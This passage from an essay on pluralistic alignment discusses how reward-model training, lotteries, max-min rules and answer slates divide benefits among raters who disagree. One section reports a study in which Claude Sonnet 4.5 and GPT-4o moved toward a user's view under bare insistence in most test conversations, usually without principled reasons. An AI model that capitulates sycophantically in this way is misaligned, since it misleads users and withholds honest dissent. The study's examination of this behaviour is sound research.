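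If raters always chose the answer that benefits them more, a 60–40 split would look the same whether the 40 stood to gain 3 units or 0.3. But people waver more when they have less at stake, and Gölz and colleagues use this as a clue to intensity. Suppose raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with one unit of benefit counting as one point of score. Each of the 60 then picks A over B 73.1 per cent of the time, and each of the 40 picks A only 4.7 per cent of the time. The pooled support for A is

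$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.047 = 0.458$$

B beats A with 54.2 per cent of the choices, although 60 people in 100 gain more from A. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A, each with 54.6 per cent. A reward model fitted to these choices would rank the answers by average benefit.

This depends on how much people waver. If everyone were twice as decisive, A's support would rise to 52.9 per cent and A would win. A starts to win when raters are about 1.57 times as decisive as in the original example, so a developer who recruited more careful raters could get a worse average. Decisiveness is also an imperfect sign of benefit. If the 40 were more decisive only because they paid more attention to the task, pooling would still give their view extra weight. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the same difference in benefit makes everyone equally decisive.

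Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Here β measures how reliably raters choose the answer that benefits them more, with benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. It is unrelated to the β that set the strength of training in earlier sections. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 5.0 when β is 10. The proof uses a case in which a small minority benefits greatly from one special answer, while everyone else benefits slightly from all the others. The group sizes make every comparison split 50–50, so the data can't be used to identify the special answer, however many people take part.

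One method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, without scoring the answers. Pooling everyone's choices into one reward model can do worse. For a long best-of-N search that always returns the top-scoring answer, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of the formula above, or 25 when β is 10.

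Their most alarming result is that the distortion of pooled reward models can grow exponentially with β when training limits KL divergence. In their example, raters mostly compare each of two weak answers with a popular third one that the language model hardly ever writes. The first weak answer delights a tiny minority, and the second helps the majority a little. The first beats the popular answer slightly more often than the second does, so it gets a higher score and training pushes the model towards it. The majority loses in this case, so distortion does not always come at a minority's expense.

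Haghtalab also co-wrote the 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, in which Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the model writes. They prove that without this mismatch, and with a cap on extreme scores, the distortion of pooled training grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that such training does not usually break down just because users differ.

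The reply defends pooled feedback well against the charge that it wastes average benefit, but it does not answer the objection that B leaves 60 people with nothing. Pooling can also fail in the opposite direction, by favouring an answer that nobody much wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equal groups of people who read summaries. The first group gets 4 units of benefit from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and nothing from a short one. The second has the reverse preference, and the third benefits only from a medium summary, which gives it 1 unit. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 units, and medium ones average only 1. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others by 50.3 to 49.7, and best-of-N would return it whenever it was among the candidates.

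### Protecting whoever gains least

Max-min reward training aims for the outcome that C represents. A method called MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, infers groups of like-minded raters from their choices and trains the language model for whichever group it serves worst. In symbols, the developer looks for the model π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(y)\right]$$

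where r_u(y) is the reward of answer y for group u. In the example, this selects C. Mixing A and B at random cannot match it, since the best mix returns A three-quarters of the time and gives everyone 0.75 units on average.

Shirali and colleagues raise the serious objection that comparisons show how much better one answer is than another for the same person, but not how well off that person is to begin with. If we added 1 unit to every answer's value for each of the 60, their choices would not change, because the gaps between answers would stay the same. But the 60 would now get 2 units from A, 1 from B and 1.8 from C. Always returning C would still give the 40 only 0.8 units each, while returning C on two-thirds of runs and B on the rest would give everyone about 1.53 on average. The max-min rule would therefore switch from C alone to that mix, even though the data had not changed. Ranking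 answers by their average value would give the same order as before, since every average would rise by 0.6. Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted sum of people's rewards avoids this problem in general, and they recommend equal weights because any others would need a strong justification.

A max-min rule needs a zero point that everyone accepts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) sets zero at the benefit a person would get if the system chose between two answers at random. This makes the rule workable, though someone could reasonably prefer another baseline, such as having no answer at all.

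The rule also needs more data from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50–50 result. Two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild conditions, so developers could solve this by recording which choices came from the same rater.

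Some people will think that max-min gives too much power to whoever is hardest to please. If one answer gave 99 people 10 units each and the last person nothing, the rule would reject it in favour of an answer that gave everyone 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a compromise that maximises the average while keeping everyone at or above a minimum. With a minimum of 0.5 units in the A, B and C example, the best policy returns C on 62.5 per cent of runs and B on the rest. The average is 0.95, higher than with C alone, and each of the 60 still gets 0.5 on average across runs.

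They calculated the effects of such minimums from the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Maximising average benefit, using pooled training and following randomly chosen raters each left some people worse off than random choices did. A minimum removed harm beyond the chosen level but lowered the average benefit, and higher minimums lowered it more. Most of that reduction came from accommodating a small number of people. Whether to accept it is again the moral question, but a developer can at least see how large it is.

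### Drawing lots when raters can lie

Raters who know the rule may misreport what they want. If the system maximised average benefit, the 60 could claim that A was worth 3 units to each of them. A's apparent average would rise from 0.6 to 1.8, and A would beat B.

Random dictatorship, the draw by support in the table, removes this temptation. The system picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Someone who lies gets a worse result if drawn and changes nothing otherwise. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this also holds for a wider family of rules, which includes a simple majority vote on each choice between two answers. Wanting honest raters is therefore not enough reason to prefer the lottery to majority rule. Unlike majority rule, though, the lottery gives each group a share of the results that matches its share of the people drawn from.

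The lottery ignores how much people have at stake, which can lower the average benefit. In the example, the average is 0.84, compared with 0.90 from tossing a fair coin between A and B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery's share of the best possible gain, measured against such a coin toss, can be arbitrarily small. In the worst cases, a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. They did not find this pattern in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems or chatbot answers, where the lottery lost only a limited part of the possible benefit.

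The same paper shows that, under certain assumptions, ordinary pooled training produces a model with the same average effect on each person as a system that draws a rater at random for every question and follows that rater's choice. The assumptions include that people's preferences depend in a simple way on measurable features of the answers, and that the model keeps choosing at random, with the odds that the scores imply. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers, such a model returns it 60 per cent of the time, whereas best-of-N returns it every time both are among the candidates. On this account, choosing at random with those odds already gives minorities a share of the answers, and best-of-N removes that share by always taking the highest-scoring one.

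### Places on a slate

If a system shows several answers, it needs a rule for choosing them. Justified representation, a condition from the theory of committee elections, sets a minimum standard for that rule. As Hafid and colleagues define it, a slate of k answers for n people meets the condition if every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same answer includes someone who approves of an answer on the slate.

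With 100 people and two places, a group needs 50 members to have a claim. The 60 who want A qualify, but the 40 who want B do not, so a slate of A and a reworded version of A would meet the condition. The table's slate of A and B is a good choice, but the condition does not require it. With three places, the threshold falls to 34 people, and the slate has to include something that at least one of the 40 approves of.

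What people count as approval also matters. If everyone approved of C as a tolerable compromise, C alone would meet the condition, and the system could fill the other places with any answers. Hafid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two very popular opinions satisfy the condition for a slate of seven. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns about the same number of people to each place. For a slate of two, the rule could assign A 50 of its 60 supporters. The other place would have to serve the remaining ten and the 40 who want B, and C is the only answer that gives something to all 50.

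Hafid and colleagues tested these conditions on two questions about protests that divided Americans. Selecting the opinions with the most approvals left about as many people without an opinion they approved of as selecting at random did, and sometimes more. The rules based on justified representation did much better, especially when there were two or three places to fill.

All of this assumes that the opinions have already been written. Halpern and colleagues mention generative social choice, in which a language model writes new statements for the slate, as one way AI could support group decisions. This could help when no existing statement expresses the minority's view. But nobody has voted on a new statement, so the system has to predict who would approve of it, and the minority depends on that prediction being right.

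A system that knows something about its users could give different people different answers, so that groups need not compete for places. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to do this. They aim for a single policy that does well for every group on a list, compared with the best fixed mix of answers for that group, even when people belong to several groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same mix.

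If the 60 got A and the 40 got B, the average would be 1.8 units, the same as with the slate but without the extra reading. But the developer has to name the groups in advance and be able to tell who belongs to them. Small groups also need more data. The same guarantee requires about ten times as many comparisons in total for a group with 4 per cent of users as for one with 40 per cent.

### Why show people views they don't hold

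Counting benefits can justify giving the 40 their own answer, but it gives no reason to show B to the 60. The reasons for showing B to the 60 concern legitimacy, learning and autonomy, and they support different rules.

The argument from legitimacy starts from an idea in democratic theory, cited by Hafid and colleagues, that a collective decision is legitimate if the people it affects can take part in the deliberation behind it. If officials read a machine-made selection of public comments that leaves out a minority, that minority loses part of its say. The argument is strong when applied to public consultations and questions such as gun control, but weaker for private advice, because one family's decision about a grandmother does not bind other families.

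People can also learn from dissent. Many of those who think sharing a home with ageing parents is a bad idea may have tried it, and a reader who is about to agree to it would benefit from knowing what went wrong. Learning of this kind mainly benefits the majority. It is a reason to include a well-reasoned minority view even if hardly anyone holds it, but not to give views proportional shares of the answers, because a reader who has understood an argument gains little from seeing it in 24 answers out of 100.

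Autonomy matters because readers often have information the system lacks. Only the reader can tell whether she is one of the people A would help. Showing both answers, or asking a question first, lets her decide, while a random draw does not. Someone who cares mainly about autonomy should therefore prefer a slate to a lottery, even though both give the minority more than best-of-N does.

### When the user pushes back

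Even if the search keeps a view, the model can abandon it one message later. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that pluralism depends on how a model handles disagreement within a conversation. The model should acknowledge the limits of any view it presents and point out when values conflict. It should also change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a value nobody had considered, and not because the user insists. The paper calls this third requirement repair.

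Their argument challenges distributional pluralism in particular. A chatbot that agrees with whatever each user already thinks would tell the 60 who favour A that A is right and the 40 who favour B that B is right. Together, its answers would match the population's views perfectly, but nobody would meet an opposing view. By the count of benefits, this is as good as the best outcome in the table. Anyone who finds it unsatisfactory must think that people are owed something besides the answer they like best.

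Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a claim involving values, gets a reply, and then insists on a stronger version without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of them. The older GPT-4o did so in 81.4 per cent of a subset of 100. Human coders judged that only 18.4 per cent of Claude's changes of position and 11.2 per cent of GPT-4o's were principled. Both models changed position most readily on personal and professional matters, where there were few facts to cite.

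These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, so moving towards it may sometimes have been right. The coders also had to record unclear cases as capitulation. And because the user never offered a new argument, a model could change its position on principle only if it came up with one itself. The experiment is better evidence that the models often dropped their objections under pressure than of how they respond to good reasons. Even so, it reveals a gap in tests of diverse search, which usually stop at the first answer and so miss cases where a system shows A and B but withdraws B as soon as an A supporter objects, leaving little benefit from the search.

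Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the standard for a principled change is open to dispute. A strict coder might accept only published evidence as a reason, while another might accept personal experience, moral intuition or the traditions of an Indigenous community. They suggest reporting how the results vary with the standard, or choosing coders whose standards resemble those of the people who will use the system.

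### Which views and which minorities

Showing a minority view can mislead people about how much support it has. If 97 per cent of specialists accept a claim and 3 per cent reject it, giving each side a paragraph of equal length will suggest that specialists are evenly split. The usual remedy is to state how much support each side has, but on most questions nobody has surveyed the relevant population. Popular support also differs from evidence, so a chatbot can report that a quarter of the public holds a false belief about a vaccine without presenting that belief as a reasonable option.

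Harmful views create a harder problem for the rules in this section, which all take people's preferences as given. Suppose the 40 get their 3 units from B because it humiliates the other 60. Average benefit would count their enjoyment like any other, and a lottery would return B 40% of the time. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism that pooled training averages away disagreement, but argues for putting a "non-negotiable objective floor" ahead of pluralism. It concedes that this floor would rule out a great many preferences people actually have.

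Such a floor is easy to defend when it excludes incitement to violence, and much harder when it excludes a traditional view of marriage or of duty to parents. A company that asked its usual raters where to set the floor would bring back the majority rule that pluralism was meant to correct. One safeguard is to decide which views are harmful separately from scoring answers, and to publish a list of the excluded views with reasons. Users could then at least see whether a view was missing because someone judged it harmful or because it scored slightly too low. They can't tell the difference when the company uses one reward model for both decisions.

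Even among harmless views, there are too many minorities to represent them all. Everyone belongs to several, depending on whether we sort people by religion, income, health or opinion. Under justified representation, a group with 2 per cent of the population has no claim until the slate has 50 places. A developer who uses named groups can protect smaller groups, but leaves out people who share a view without sharing a demographic label. A group's claim could also depend on how much it has at stake in the answer. On the question of ageing parents, people who need daily care are a small group with an unusually large stake, and a rule based only on numbers would give them very little.

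### If some moral questions have correct answers

So far, this section has considered only how to divide benefits among people who want different things. But if slavery is wrong, it is wrong regardless of how many raters say so, and a lottery that sometimes selected a defense of it would be selecting false answers. Someone who believes that many moral questions have answers that don't depend on raters' opinions will see less reason to preserve variety.

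This belief supports majority selection only if the majority tends to be right. Suppose 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being correct. By Condorcet's jury theorem, their majority is correct about 98 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 2 per cent if each rater has only a 40 per cent chance. Real raters are also not independent, since people who grew up with the same prejudice will make the same mistake. Opponents of slavery were once a minority in many places, and a reward model trained on the opinions of the time would have scored their arguments low.

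If a question has a correct answer, there is less reason to give each view a share of the answers proportional to its support, but more reason to hear dissent, as long as we are unsure which answer is correct. Returning a view in 40 per cent of answers because 40 per cent of people hold it would make little sense. A better rule would keep the best argument against the leading view where readers can find it, and give it more room when the evidence is less certain. High-scoring answers to moral dilemmas resemble one another, but that does not settle which questions have correct answers.

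Correct answers may also differ from person to person. Moving in together could be right for one family and wrong for another because of their health, money and history, without either family being mistaken about ethics. If the example is such a case, A is better for the 60 and B is better for the 40. The correct response to a stranger would then be to ask which group she belongs to, and a selection rule can give that response only if one of the candidates is that question.
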